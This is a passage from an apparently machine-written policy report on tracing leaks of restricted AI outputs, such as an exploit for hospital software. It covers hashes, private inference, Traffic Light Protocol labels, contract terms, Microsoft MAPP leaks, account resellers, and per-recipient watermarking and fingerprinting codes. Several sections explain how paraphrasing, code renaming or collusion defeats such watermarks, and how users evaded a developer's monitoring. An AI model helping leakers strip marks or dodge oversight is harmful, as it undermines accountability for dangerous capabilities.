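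This works only if the two texts are identical. If the person who posted the exploit renamed one variable or deleted a comment, the hashes would not match, and the developer would learn nothing. A model also tends to surround its code with explanation, so a hash of the whole answer would not match a file that contained only the code. The developer could fix this by hashing each block of code separately, but an edited block still would not match, and someone who leaks an exploit on purpose has good reason to edit it.

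A failed match therefore can't rule anyone out. The developer would then know only which accounts used the model and when. It might be able to list the customers who used the model before the leak, but with hundreds of active accounts, the list would be long.

Hashes are more useful for checking the customer's copy, which the developer can do without storing the text itself. If the vendor hands over its transcript of 14 March, the developer can hash it and compare the result with the hash it stored that day. A match shows that the vendor has not edited the transcript. If the vendor denies that the session happened, the stored hash shows that the model sent the account an answer, although not what the answer was.

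Neither company's announcement mentions keeping hashes for this purpose. Some customers would object, because a developer that keeps hashes can test whether a customer received any text the developer already has. This reduces privacy, but much less than storing the conversation would. Keeping hashes seems a fair condition for using a restricted capability, even if a developer does not impose it on customers of its ordinary models.

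### Hiding the text while the model runs

All of these arrangements restrict what people can read, but *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out that software written by the developer still has to unlock the text to scan it. When the two companies announced their schemes, neither had explained in detail how this would work or published an independent audit of its design.

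*OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 25 November OpenAI began piloting a stricter approach with a small group of business customers. The system processes their prompts inside isolated hardware meant to hide the text even from OpenAI. The hardware also produces a signed statement of what software it is running, a process called *attestation*, so that an outsider can check that nobody has swapped in a version that copies the text.

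Attestation could give customers a better reason to trust the monitoring than a written promise, but it has unsolved problems. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an OpenAI engineer who builds privacy-preserving infrastructure, lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the challenges. For example, an engineer investigating an incident may need to see the text that the system was built to hide.

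Private Inference would also remove a fallback. A developer that suspects an account can now start saving its conversations, if the contract or a court allows it. With sealed hardware, the developer could do this only by changing the software, and attestation would reveal the change to the customer. The software could still send out a hash of each answer, and customers could check that it sent nothing more. OpenAI would have to add this hashing before an exploit leaked, because it could not later hash text it had never been able to see.

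## What happens when a recipient passes the material on?

In the hospital case, the exploit reached the forum through two transfers that the developer had no part in. The agency forwarded the report to its contractor on 9 April, and the contractor's employee posted the exploit on 21 April. No log on the developer's servers could have recorded either transfer. The developer could only attach rules when it sent the report, and rely on the agency and every later recipient to follow them.

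### Rules that travel with a report

Under *originator consent*, a recipient must ask whoever supplied the material before giving it to anyone else. The developer's entry 214 required Osei, the agency's analyst, to get written consent before sharing the report with anyone except the agency staff on the case. If he had asked on 9 April, the developer could have refused, or it could have agreed and added the contractor to its log. Either way, it would have known about the contractor before the leak. The drawback is that asking takes time. An agency trying to protect hospitals may not want to wait for a company to reply, and an analyst in a hurry may just forward the file.

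Security teams often use a quicker method, the Traffic Light Protocol, in which the sender labels material to show how widely it may be shared. *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, published by FIRST, an international association of security response teams, defines four labels and a stricter variant of one of them. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, adopted this version of the protocol in November 2022, according to its *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Definitions and Usage*. The table applies the labels to the report that the agency received.

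| Label | Who may receive the material | Effect on the hospital report |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients | Osei could not have shown it to a colleague |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | Agency staff on the case could have read it |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus the organisation's clients who need to know | The agency could also have sent it to hospitals |
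| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's community, but not through public channels | Security staff across the field could have passed it around |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | The employee could have posted it on the forum |

FIRST defines clients as those who receive cybersecurity services from an organisation, and for teams with national responsibilities it also includes their constituents. Under the ordinary amber label, the agency could therefore have sent a working exploit to every hospital that it thought needed one. But it would probably have needed permission to send the same file to the contractor, which provides services to the agency and is not its client. AMBER+STRICT would have suited this report better. FIRST also lets senders add their own restrictions, so the developer could have ruled out sending the exploit to contractors.

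A label leaves no record of what recipients do with the material. FIRST does not ask recipients to log anything, and it did not design the protocol to handle licensing terms or encryption. If the agency had ignored the label, it would have broken a professional norm, but the developer would probably have needed a contract to do anything about it.

The developer could instead require the agency to log each further transfer, as police forces do when they pass on criminal histories. The agency's log would then name the contractor. But the contractor has promised the developer nothing, so it has no duty to record which of its employees opened the report. To get those records, the developer would have to make the agency hold each new recipient to the same terms, including keeping a log and imposing the terms on any later recipient. The agency should also send the developer a copy of each log entry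 within a day or so. Otherwise an investigator has to question one organisation after another, and one slow reply can delay the search.

None of these rules would have stopped the contractor's employee, who could ignore them all. But if the agency and the contractor had followed them, the investigator would have had a list of the contractor's staff who opened the report, including that employee.

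Encryption can make originator consent harder to skip. Suppose the developer encrypts the report and gives the key only to Osei. If he forwards the encrypted file, the contractor has to ask the developer for a key, and the request creates a log entry. Osei could still decrypt the report and send an unencrypted copy, but he would have to do so deliberately.

### What OpenAI's contract covers

Customers of OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme agree to an addendum to their main contract. The full English text appears in the Telugu version of the programme's application form. The addendum is fairly strict about who may use the model, but it has no clause specifically about who may receive its output.

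Suppose the vendor in the hospital case had an account for an OpenAI model under these terms. The table shows how the terms would apply to several things the vendor might do.

| What the vendor does | Treatment under the addendum |
|---|---|
| Gives an outside contractor an engineer's login | Forbidden |
| Sells the contractor time on the model | Forbidden without OpenAI's written consent |
| Emails the contractor an exploit that the model wrote, to help fix the flaw | No clause forbids it |
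| Posts the exploit publicly before there is a patch | Probably a breach, because it helps attackers |
| Suspects that an engineer used the model to attack a stranger | Must tell OpenAI immediately |
| Learns that the contractor leaked the exploit | No clear duty to tell OpenAI |

The third row depends on the distinction between access and outputs. The customer may not "share or sell access to the capabilities" without consent, but emailing someone an exploit doesn't give them access to the model. The ban on "cyber abuse" limits some sharing of outputs, since a customer may not use the service to help attackers, but it expressly permits responsible disclosure. A vendor that sends an exploit to a contractor for repair work seems to be within the rules, even if the contractor is careless.

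The duty to give notice has a similar limit. It covers unauthorised use of the approved logins and any use of the programme for an unapproved purpose. The customer has to report a stolen login, but if a thief steals a folder of exploits that the model wrote last month, the customer could argue that nobody has misused a login and that it has nothing to report.

The addendum does not require anyone to log onward sharing, and it gives OpenAI no express right to audit the customer. The closest provision lets OpenAI demand more documentation or assurances before it allows a customer to continue. After a leak, OpenAI could use this to ask the vendor for a list of everyone who received the exploit. But the vendor would have had no duty to keep such a list, and the threat of losing access means little to a customer that has finished with the model. A customer's main contract may add confidentiality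 or audit terms, particularly if the customer negotiated it.

Additional terms for government customers forbid resale, embedding the model in products, and use by downstream third parties. Contractors and security firms may use the government version only to support the approved work. These terms are stricter, but they too restrict use of the model and do not mention passing on a finding.

OpenAI has a good reason not to ban customers from sharing outputs, because a vendor that finds a flaw in another company's code needs to tell that company. OpenAI could instead require customers to record everyone outside their own organization to whom they send a working exploit for an unpatched flaw, and to give OpenAI the list if the exploit leaks. Most customers would rarely have to add an entry.

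### How Glasswing's terms changed

Anthropic later relaxed its original rules for Glasswing partners. At first, partners kept what they found inside the programme and reported it to Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Loosening the Secrecy Around Claude Mythos* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic had made users sign confidentiality agreements. Babu (2026), in *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*, reports a slightly different account from a company spokesperson, who said that Glasswing had never had a separate non-disclosure agreement and that partners had asked for the confidentiality terms in their contracts because they feared becoming targets.

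Under the looser terms of May 2026, partners may share tools and code as well as findings, with recipients including regulators, journalists and the public. Responsible-disclosure norms still apply, which The Next Web interprets as including allowing time for patches and limiting detail that would help an attacker.

The change was sensible, because a partner may find a flaw in code that hundreds of other companies use, and a confidentiality rule would have kept the partner from warning them. But partners no longer need consent, and neither the spokesperson's statement nor Anthropic's June announcement of new partners mentions a duty to record what they share. If a Glasswing finding leaks after a partner shares it, Anthropic may have to ask that partner who received it. Anthropic could have relaxed the consent rule and required a log instead.

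### Leaks from Microsoft's early warnings

Microsoft has dealt with onward sharing for much longer than AI developers have. In 2008 it started MAPP, a programme that gives security firms early details of software flaws, because attackers were studying each month's patches to work out what they fixed. The details give firms time to build defences, but a firm that passes them on gives attackers the same head start.

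In March 2012, Microsoft patched a serious flaw in the Windows feature that lets people control a computer remotely. Two days later, it learned of public code that used the flaw to knock unpatched machines out of service. Wee (2012), writing for Microsoft in *Proof-of-concept code available for MS12-020*, said the code appeared to match details the company had given MAPP members under a strict non-disclosure agreement.

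Most of the public evidence came from the code. Luigi Auriemma, who had found the flaw, recognised his own work in it, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor From MAPP After NDA Violations*. He had given that work to the Zero Day Initiative, which passes flaws on to software companies and denied leaking it. The public code also contained markers that Microsoft's security team used, which suggested that the copy had passed through Microsoft. But if every member's copy had the same markers, they could not have shown which member was responsible.

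In May, Microsoft expelled DPtech. Wee (2012) wrote in *MAPP Update* that Microsoft's investigation had found that DPtech breached its agreement. Microsoft would not explain how it had identified DPtech or exactly what the firm had done, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Fingers Chinese Firewall/IPS Vendor In Windows Exploit Leak*. Outsiders therefore cannot check Microsoft's conclusion. They also do not know whether DPtech's managers chose to leak the code or one employee did it alone.

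The inquiry after the SharePoint attacks of 2025 produced no public conclusion. Hackers breached more than 400 agencies and companies, including the body that looks after American nuclear weapons. They got around a patch that Microsoft released on 8 July, ProPublica reported. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative told Reuters that the most likely explanation was a leak by someone in MAPP, according to Outlook Business. He had relevant expertise, but his employer, Trend Micro, ran the hacking contest where the flaw came to light, as MSPoweruser's *Microsoft Probes MAPP Leak After Chinese Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws* notes. Microsoft's spokesperson declined to comment on the findings and said there were "multiple working theories on the cause", according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025).

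| Incident | What Microsoft concluded publicly | What remained suspected or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Windows flaw, 2012 | DPtech breached its agreement | How Microsoft knew, what DPtech did and why |
| Exchange email servers, 2021 | A Chinese espionage group carried out the attacks | Whether at least two Chinese members leaked details, as Microsoft suspected |
| SharePoint, 2025 | Hackers linked to China carried out the attacks | Whether any member leaked details |

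In July 2025 Microsoft stopped sending exploit code to members of the programme in countries that require firms to report flaws to their governments. A non-disclosure agreement gives little protection if the law requires the recipient to break it. China has had such a reporting law since 2021, and it gives a company 48 hours to report a flaw that it identifies. This may not cover flaws that a company learns about from Microsoft, but Microsoft evidently did not want to rely on that distinction.

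Microsoft's current rules require applicants to disclose any duty to report flaws to third parties. Members with such a duty get only general information, six hours before the patches come out, while the most trusted members can get details five days ahead. Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Baidu were still on the member list in June 2026. Limiting early information reduces the harm from a leak without requiring Microsoft to prove who leaked. However, it is unfair to honest firms in China and does nothing about dishonest firms in countries that don't legally require such reports.

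After each monthly update, every member must also send Microsoft one report giving feedback on the information and another listing the flaws the member built protections against. Microsoft's published rules do not require members to report who saw the information. Adding a list of those people would be a fairly small burden, since members already write two reports a month.

### Passing on access to a model

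A recipient can also pass on a capability by sharing a login or reselling access. The best-documented cases in 2026 involved people in China using American models that the developers do not offer there. Many of the figures on these cases come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, of using Claude's answers to train their own models, a technique called *distillation*. By Anthropic's count, the companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In September, it accused Moonshot of more than 23 million exchanges between May and July, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot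 & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*.

MiniMax, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which Anthropic has also accused, did not respond to CNBC's requests for comment, according to Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*. OpenAI and Google have reported similar attempts.

Much of this traffic went through resellers. A reseller opens many accounts and sends its customers' requests through them, so dozens of people may share an account, and each person's requests may be spread over dozens of accounts. Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic banned an account, the network opened another.

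Independent researchers have confirmed that such services are common. Help Net Security's *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (2026) reports that Team Cymru, a company that studies internet traffic, found more than 80,000 relay servers that let people in China reach American models. A developer that receives a request through a relay sees only the relay, not who sent the request or where they are. Team Cymru saw seventeen relays send about 81 gigabytes to Anthropic in eight days, but it could not read the requests, so it could not tell whether anyone was using the answers for distillation.

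The reseller may have the records that the developer lacks. Most of the relays run one of two free programs, and the newer one has user accounts and bills each user separately. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) describes a service whose operator can read every customer's prompts. Researchers at Okta, a security company, learned from a badly configured page that the service had 881 users. If one of them had obtained an exploit, the operator might be able to identify that user from its records. But an illegal reseller is unlikely to answer an investigator's questions, and it is also a recipient of everything that passes through its servers. Poison Claude advertised ordinary Claude models, and there is no sign that it sold access to Mythos.

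Some recipients may not know which model they used. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot secretly sent its own customers' questions to Claude and presented the answers as its own model's work. It allegedly did this with nearly 300,000 customer requests in one ten-day period. A company can also get a model's outputs without an account by buying transcripts. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, trained on Claude transcripts it had bought from data vendors.

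Anthropic says it traced each of the campaigns it described in February to a particular company, using internet addresses, request metadata and tips from other firms. In DeepSeek's case, it says it identified individual researchers. If this is right, a developer can sometimes use its logs to identify recipients it never approved. However, Anthropic found the campaigns through repeated patterns across millions of requests. A person who asks a reseller for one exploit would leave far less evidence.

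Restricted models are harder to resell in bulk because applicants have to prove that they are real organisations. The greater danger is that someone with legitimate access lets others in. In the Mythos Preview case, the contractor's worker reportedly opened the model to colleagues. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* adds that the group asked the model only for simple things, such as websites, to avoid attracting Anthropic's attention. Software that looks for dangerous requests would have found none. A developer would have a better chance of noticing such a group from where and when it logged in.

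### Getting recipients to report their own breaches

Suppose Osei knows on 9 April that he needs the developer's consent, but forwards the report without it because the contractor is waiting. Logging the transfer would create written proof that he broke the agreement, and the developer will probably never find out if he doesn't log it. A rule that requires both consent and a log therefore tends to produce logs that include permitted transfers but omit breaches.

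Penalties can make recipients less willing to report misuse. A customer of OpenAI's programme must report misuse of its account immediately, but OpenAI may then end its access without a refund. If the misuse breaches the addendum and someone harmed by it makes a claim against OpenAI, the customer must cover the cost, without the usual limits on its liability. The customer owes this money whether or not it reports the misuse, but a report makes the breach much easier to prove. A company whose engineer has done something reckless might reasonably fear that it will lose more money by reporting the misuse than by staying silent.

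A safe harbour would give recipients more reason to report unauthorised transfers. The developer could promise not to end access or claim damages if the recipient made the transfer for a legitimate purpose and reports it within two days. Osei would then have had good reason to report the transfer by 11 April, and the developer could have asked the contractor to delete the exploit ten days before it appeared on the forum. The promise should not cover selling an exploit or giving it to attackers, since otherwise a thief could gain protection by reporting the transfer. A safe harbour would not have affected the employee who deliberately posted the exploit, but it would have helped investigators find his employer.

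The developer could also ask for the right to check recipients' records. A large security company might let an auditor compare its log with its outgoing mail. A government agency probably would not let a private company do this, and the volunteers who maintain an open-source project may not have a log to inspect. A smaller, more realistic test would be to pick a report at random and give the recipient a week to list everyone who has opened it, with the file server's records as evidence. A recipient that couldn't produce the list would get less detail next time.

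Sending less material to fewer people works even if recipients are dishonest. The contractor only had to find out how many hospitals ran the program, which required just the program's name and version number. If the agency had removed the exploit before forwarding the report, the employee could not have posted it. The developer could have made this easy by sending a short description labelled TLP:AMBER and the exploit in a separate file labelled TLP:RED. Osei would then have needed permission to show the exploit to colleagues who were going to test hospitals, but that is a reasonable requirement for the most dangerous part of the report.

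When only a small group gets early details, some defenders learn about the flaw late. A security firm outside the group may need days to build protection after a patch comes out, and attackers can study the patch in the meantime. So developers should usually reduce the detail they share before they reduce the number of recipients. They could also give their most trusted partners information earlier, as Microsoft does, and reserve the fullest reports for recipients that keep good records of onward sharing, which would give recipients a reason to keep honest logs.

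## Can a leaked output be traced to the person who received it?

In the hospital case, an exact copy of the report on the forum could have come from the vendor, the coordinator or the agency. The developer could have told their copies apart by sending each of them a slightly different file. When users run a model themselves, the developer can similarly steer its choice of words so that everything it writes for account 417 contains that number in hidden form. Both methods identify the copy or account the text came from, unless somebody has rewritten the text heavily enough to remove the differences or the hidden number.

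### A different copy for each recipient

Suppose the developer picks two places in the report where the exact wording does not matter. In one it can write "attacker" or "intruder", and in the other "crash" or "failure". It counts the first word of each pair as 0 and the second as 1, so that each recipient has a two-digit code:

| Recipient | First place | Second place | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | attacker | failure | 01 |
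| Coordinator | intruder | crash | 10 |
| Agency | intruder | failure | 11 |

The developer adds the code and the hash of the recipient's file to that recipient's log entry. If the forum's copy contains "intruder" and "failure", its code is 11, which matches entry 214, the disclosure to the agency. The hash would be enough to trace an exact copy, since the three files now have different hashes. If the leaker has changed something else, such as the title, the hash no longer matches, but the wording can still identify the recipient.

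Each two-way choice holds one *bit*, a 0 or a 1, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible copies. Film distributors can use the same method with scenes instead of words. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach, 2024) gives the example of a distributor who sends reviewers copies of a film that differ slightly in particular scenes, then reads the pattern from any copy that leaks.

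Writing variants by hand is practical for three recipients but not for two hundred. A language model could write them instead. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (Fernandez, Sander and colleagues, 2025) tests models that reword finished texts while adding a hidden pattern tied to a secret key. A developer could use a different key for each recipient. In one reworded Dickens passage, the pattern was strong enough that unmarked text would match it only about once in 60,000 times. But the model also dropped the crumb of cheese from Scrooge's list of foods that might explain the ghost. If a security report lost an affected software version in the same way, a hospital running that version could be left exposed, so someone would need to check every copy against the original.

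### An account number in the model's word choices

A developer that gives users access to a model does not know what the model will write, so it cannot prepare copies in advance. It can instead use a *watermark*, a hidden pattern in the model's word choices. The simplest watermarks show only that a particular model wrote the text, but a *multi-bit* watermark also carries a message, such as an account number.

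This example simplifies a method from *HiMark* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). A model is writing a sentence for account 5, which is 101 in binary, and six of the words could vary. At each of those six places, the software uses a secret key and the preceding words to decide which bit of the account number to write and to label each possible word 0 or 1. The model then uses a word whose label matches that bit.

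| Bit to write | Value needed | Possible words and their labels | Word used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 0 | flaw (1), bug (0) | bug |
| First | 1 | attackers (1), intruders (0) | attackers |
| Third | 1 | control (0), operate (1) | operate |
| First | 1 | program (1), software (0) | program |
| Second | 0 | a (0), any (1) | a |
| Third | 1 | password (1), login (0) | password |

The resulting sentence, "A bug lets attackers operate the program without a password", looks ordinary. To read the number, the developer uses the key to find each word's label and the bit it belongs to, then counts the labels as votes for that bit's value. The first bit has two votes for 1, the second two for 0, and the third two for 1, so the number is 101.

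If somebody changes "operate" to "control", the third bit has one vote for 0 and one for 1. HiMark's labels depend on the two preceding tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so changing one word can also spoil the votes of the next two tokens. Longer texts make up for this by giving each bit more votes. In a text of 300 tokens, each bit of a 32-bit message gets about nine votes. By Zhu and colleagues' formula, a text needs about 260 usable tokens for a 99% chance that all 32 bits get at least one vote.

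Twenty bits can identify one account among about a million, since 2<sup>20</sup> is 1,048,576. Identifying one of the roughly 5,000 people who might use the top tier of Anthropic's cyber programme would take only 13 bits.

A watermark would be particularly useful when the developer has stored no text. The developer needs only the leaked text and the key to read the number. It could still identify account 417 on day 90, two months after a 30-day retention rule would have required deleting the session, and it would not have to keep anything the customer wrote.

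Favouring words with the right label slightly changes how the model writes. *PURA* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to avoid this. A model normally picks its next word partly by chance. In effect, the possible words are laid out along a line from 0 to 1, each taking up as much of the line as its probability, and a random number selects a point. PURA generates that number from the secret key, then shifts it by a distance that depends on the message, wrapping round from 1 to 0 if necessary. The shifted number is still equally likely to land anywhere on the line, so every word keeps its usual probability. Someone with the key knows the original number and can work out which shifts could have produced each word.

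This also explains why predictable text is hard to mark. If the next word is almost certain, it takes up nearly the whole line, so almost any shift gives the same word. PURA skips steps where this happens.

### What the accuracy figures count

Zhu and colleagues report 90.01% accuracy in reading 32 bits from 300 tokens after a paraphrasing model, DIPPER, rewrote the text. They set DIPPER's controls for replacing words and reordering sentences to 10 each. A stronger rewrite would presumably lower the accuracy further.

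The 90.01% accuracy figure almost certainly counts individual bits, though the paper doesn't define accuracy explicitly. The software reads the message one bit at a time, and its accuracy on texts marked with the wrong key was 50.63%, about the same as random guessing. If each bit has a 90.01% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that all 32 are right is 0.9001<sup>32</sup>, or about 3%.

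The true share could be very different, because errors may be concentrated in certain texts. If the rewriting destroyed the mark in a fifth of the texts and left it intact in the rest, average accuracy would also be 90%, but about 80% of the account numbers would be readable. Guo and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by also reporting how often the whole message is correct. The last column below assumes independent errors, except in the PURA row.

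| Method and conditions | Reported figure | Whole message correct |
|---|---|---|
| HiMark, 32 bits in 300 tokens, paraphrased | 90.01% of bits | About 3% |
| HiMark, 32 bits in 300 tokens, unedited | 97.32% of bits | About 42% |
| HiMark, 32 bits in 200 tokens, unedited | 95.57% of bits | About 23% |
| PURA, 36 bits in 200 tokens | 91.7% of messages | 91.7%, as measured |

Guo and colleagues state PURA's figure without mentioning any editing, so it should not be compared with HiMark's result for paraphrased text. Part of PURA's advantage comes from extra check bits, which help it detect and correct errors.

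A developer can often identify an account from a watermark even when some bits are wrong, by looking for the closest number on its list. Suppose it gives each account a random 32-bit number and recovers one from a leaked text with three bits wrong. With 200 accounts on the list, the chance that an innocent account's number is also within three bits of the recovered number is about 1 in 4,000. With a million accounts, the developer should expect about one innocent account to be that close. A good dissemination log shortens the list of suspects, which makes a damaged watermark much more useful.

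On paraphrased text, HiMark still did much better than the older methods Zhu and colleagues tested, which scored between 50% and 53%, barely better than guessing. When people edited 300 marked texts by hand to remove the watermark while keeping the meaning, HiMark's accuracy was 86.88%. The default message in these experiments was 8 bits long, which is enough to distinguish only 256 accounts.

### How much text it takes to name someone

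False matches become more likely as a developer checks more accounts. Suppose a test matches an innocent account once in 1,000 tries. If the developer runs it on 200 innocent accounts, there is an 18% chance of at least one false match. If it runs the test on a million, it should expect about a thousand false matches.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models*, calculate how much text a developer needs to keep the risk of accusing an innocent person low. For watermarks that leave the model's word probabilities unchanged, the developer needs roughly log<sub>2</sub>(*N*/*δ*) / *h* tokens. Here *N* is the number of accounts, *δ* is the acceptable chance of accusing anyone innocent, and *h* is the text's *entropy*, which measures in bits how unpredictable each token is.

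With a million accounts and a 1-in-1,000 risk of a false accusation, the developer needs about 30 bits to trace an output. About 20 of these identify the account, and the other 10 keep the risk that low. This takes about 30 tokens if each token has one bit of entropy, or 300 if the text is very predictable and each token has a tenth of a bit.

These figures are for unedited text, and Li and colleagues leave edited text as an open problem. They also show that some texts are long enough to prove that a model wrote them but too short to reveal which user requested them. A developer might then know that its model wrote a leaked paragraph but have no good evidence of which account requested it.

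### Recipients who mix their copies

Plain numbering fails if recipients compare their copies. In the table of report copies, the vendor has code 01 and the coordinator has 10. If they compare files, they will notice both differences and can combine "intruder" from the coordinator's copy with "failure" from the vendor's. This gives 11, the agency's code, so the developer would accuse the innocent agency instead of the two leakers.

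A *fingerprinting code* prevents this by replacing the short numbers with long, partly random strings of bits. Colluders can find the bits where their copies differ but not the bits where they agree, and every bit in the mixed copy comes from one of them. At least one colluder's string therefore matches the mixed copy much more closely than an innocent person's string is likely to. The developer accuses only people whose strings match closely enough. This usually guarantees only that at least one colluder will be found, because a group can always leak one member's copy unchanged.

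Protection against collusion requires much longer codes. Cohen and colleagues give the length of a well-known code by Tardos as 100*c*<sup>2</sup> ln(*n*)*λ* bits, where *n* is the number of recipients and *c* is the maximum number who collude. The designer can raise *λ* to make mistakes rarer.

| Colluders | Bits for 200 recipients | Bits for a million recipients |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,119*λ* | 5,526*λ* |
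| 5 | 13,246*λ* | 34,539*λ* |
| 10 | 52,983*λ* | 138,155*λ* |

Going from 200 recipients to a million makes the code about 2.6 times as long, but going from two colluders to ten makes it 25 times as long. Even with *λ* set to 1, the shortest code in the table would take nearly 12,000 tokens at PURA's density of 36 bits per 200 tokens, which is longer than many security reports. Tardos's code also assumes that the colluders leave every mark readable. Other codes can work with some bits missing, but they are even longer.

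### Tracing colluders across many conversations

Cohen and colleagues combine a fingerprinting code with a watermark, so that a developer can trace text that several users have pieced together from their conversations with a model. They start with a simple watermark that shows only whether a text is marked. The developer then does the following:

1. Give each user a string from the fingerprinting code.
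2. Make two secret keys for each position in the string, one for 0 and one for 1.
3. As the model writes, pick a random position for each block of text and mark the block with the key for the user's bit at that position.
4. After a leak, test the text with all the keys, recover as many bits as possible and compare them with the users' strings.

Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this process identifies at least one colluder and no innocent users, except with negligible probability. This holds even if the users ask many questions and adapt them to earlier answers, a case previous proofs did not cover. Without the keys, nobody can feasibly distinguish marked text from unmarked text, so the watermark should not noticeably affect the model's quality.

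A leaked text can be traced only if it contains close copies of enough blocks, and the number needed grows slightly faster than the square of the number of colluders. The blocks must also be unpredictable enough to mark, and the developer must choose the maximum number of colluders in advance.

The simple watermark has to meet strict requirements too. Cohen and colleagues prove that one existing watermark meets them, but only for blocks that the leaker copies exactly, so the guarantee doesn't cover a leaker who changes a few words in every block. If a watermark is detectable without its keys, their proof guarantees tracing only when the leak includes nearly everything the model wrote for the colluders. The scheme is therefore better suited to tracing someone who pastes long answers into a document than someone who carefully disguises them.

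Checking whether a text is marked takes little computation because the work grows with the logarithm of the number of users. Going from a thousand users to a million only doubles it. Tracing colluders is slower because the developer has to compare the recovered bits with each user's string, but a developer that already has a list of suspects can check only theirs. If the leak involves a restricted capability, that list could come from the dissemination log.

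A developer could also give each user a separate watermark key and test a leaked text with every key. Cohen and colleagues reject this for services with many millions of users because it would be too slow. It seems practical for a few thousand vetted accounts, although it would lack their scheme's protection against collusion.

### Facts, recipes and code

Most of these methods depend on wording, but the dangerous part of a sensitive output is often a fact. If a report explains that the heart-monitor program skips its password check when a certain field is too long, a reader can describe the flaw in their own words without copying any of the marks. A recipe also still works when its quantities and steps are reworded.

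A leaker can also have another model rewrite the text. Some watermarks are designed to survive this by marking the meaning of whole sentences. In *AliMark*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested one of these, SemStamp, at a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of unmarked texts. SemStamp detected 91% of marked texts before GPT-3.5 paraphrased them and 22% afterwards. The paraphrases often split or merged sentences, which disrupted the watermark. AliMark, the watermark the paper proposes, is more robust, but it shows only that a text is marked and can't be used to identify the user who received it.

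Code is hard to mark even before anyone rewrites it, because most changes would break the program. Fernandez and colleagues tried to watermark short Python programs by having models reword them. With the largest Llama model (70 billion parameters), 90 to 92% of the programs still passed their tests, but the researchers detected the mark in practically none of them at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000. A smaller model, run at a setting that made its choices more random, broke 29% of the programs it reworded and left a detectable mark in 29% of those that still worked.

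In one successful example, the model mainly renamed variables, and a leaker could rename them again in seconds. The programs averaged fewer than 200 tokens, so a longer exploit might carry a stronger mark. In the hospital case, the contractor's employee posted only the exploit, so any marks in the report's prose would have been lost.

The developer could instead vary the facts in each copy. If the flaw can be triggered in several ways, the developer could give each recipient a working example of a different way, and rewording the report would not hide which example the leaker had. This would work for only some reports, because the vendor would still need the full list to fix the flaw properly, and there may be only one way to trigger it.

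Developers can also mark each customer's copy of a model's weights. In *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Liu, Shin and Wang (2026) train 64 small additions to a model and merge a different combination of 16 into each customer's copy. When given secret phrases, the model processes text in a way that reveals the combination. Liu and colleagues report at least 98.8% accuracy, even without access to the leaked weights. *CLMTracing* (2025) proposes putting a separate identifier in each user's copy of a model that writes code. Both methods help identify who leaked the model, but not who received an exploit that the leaked model later wrote.

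### What a match proves

If the agency's copy of the hospital report had carried a mark that survived, the forum post would have led the developer to Osei, who did not leak it. The match would still have been useful, because it would have cleared the vendor and the coordinator of leaking their own copies and given the investigator a reason to ask Osei who else had the file. To trace the leak past Osei, the agency would have needed to mark the contractor's copy differently, and the contractor would have needed to add a different mark for each employee who opened it.

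Liu and colleagues mention that Mistral, a French AI company, attributed a leak of one of its models to "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of its early access customers". A mark in the weights could have identified the customer, but probably not the employee.

The recipient may also be a victim of theft. A thief who copies the report from Osei's laptop also copies the marks that identify Osei, and someone who steals the login for account 417 gets answers that contain that account's number. If the account belongs to a reseller, all its customers share the number. An investigator needs other evidence, such as login times, file-access records or signs of a break-in, to tell these cases apart.

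Someone could also frame a recipient by forging their watermark. Guo and colleagues describe attacks on some simpler watermarks in which a person asks a model enough questions to learn the watermark's pattern and imitate it. The developer's own staff could forge a watermark far more easily, because anyone with the marking keys and the list of codes can recreate any recipient's copy. A match therefore never rules out a leak by the developer. The developer could reduce this risk by keeping the keys away from the staff who handle reports and logging every use of the keys.

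A match alone justifies briefly suspending access and asking for records, but not ending a contract or naming a culprit. The accused needs to know how many accounts the developer tested and how likely a false match was. If each test has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a false match, a match is fairly strong evidence when the developer tested only the three organisations in its log, but weak evidence when it found the match by searching a million accounts.

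It is unclear whether any developer marks restricted outputs separately for each recipient. Google uses a watermark called SynthID in its Gemini model, but Zhu and colleagues describe the text version as a way to detect machine-written text, not to identify the user who received it. A developer that did mark each recipient's outputs might keep this secret, because a leaker who knew would take more care to rewrite the text. But a secret mark would not deter leaks. The developer could tell recipients that their copies are marked without explaining how.

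## What can an external audit establish?

An outside auditor who works only from a dissemination log can check whether its entries are true. To find disclosures missing from the log, the auditor has to start from evidence that the log's keepers did not write, such as outgoing mail. Even then, the audit can only cover disclosures that left a trace the auditor can access.

### Auditing the hospital developer's log

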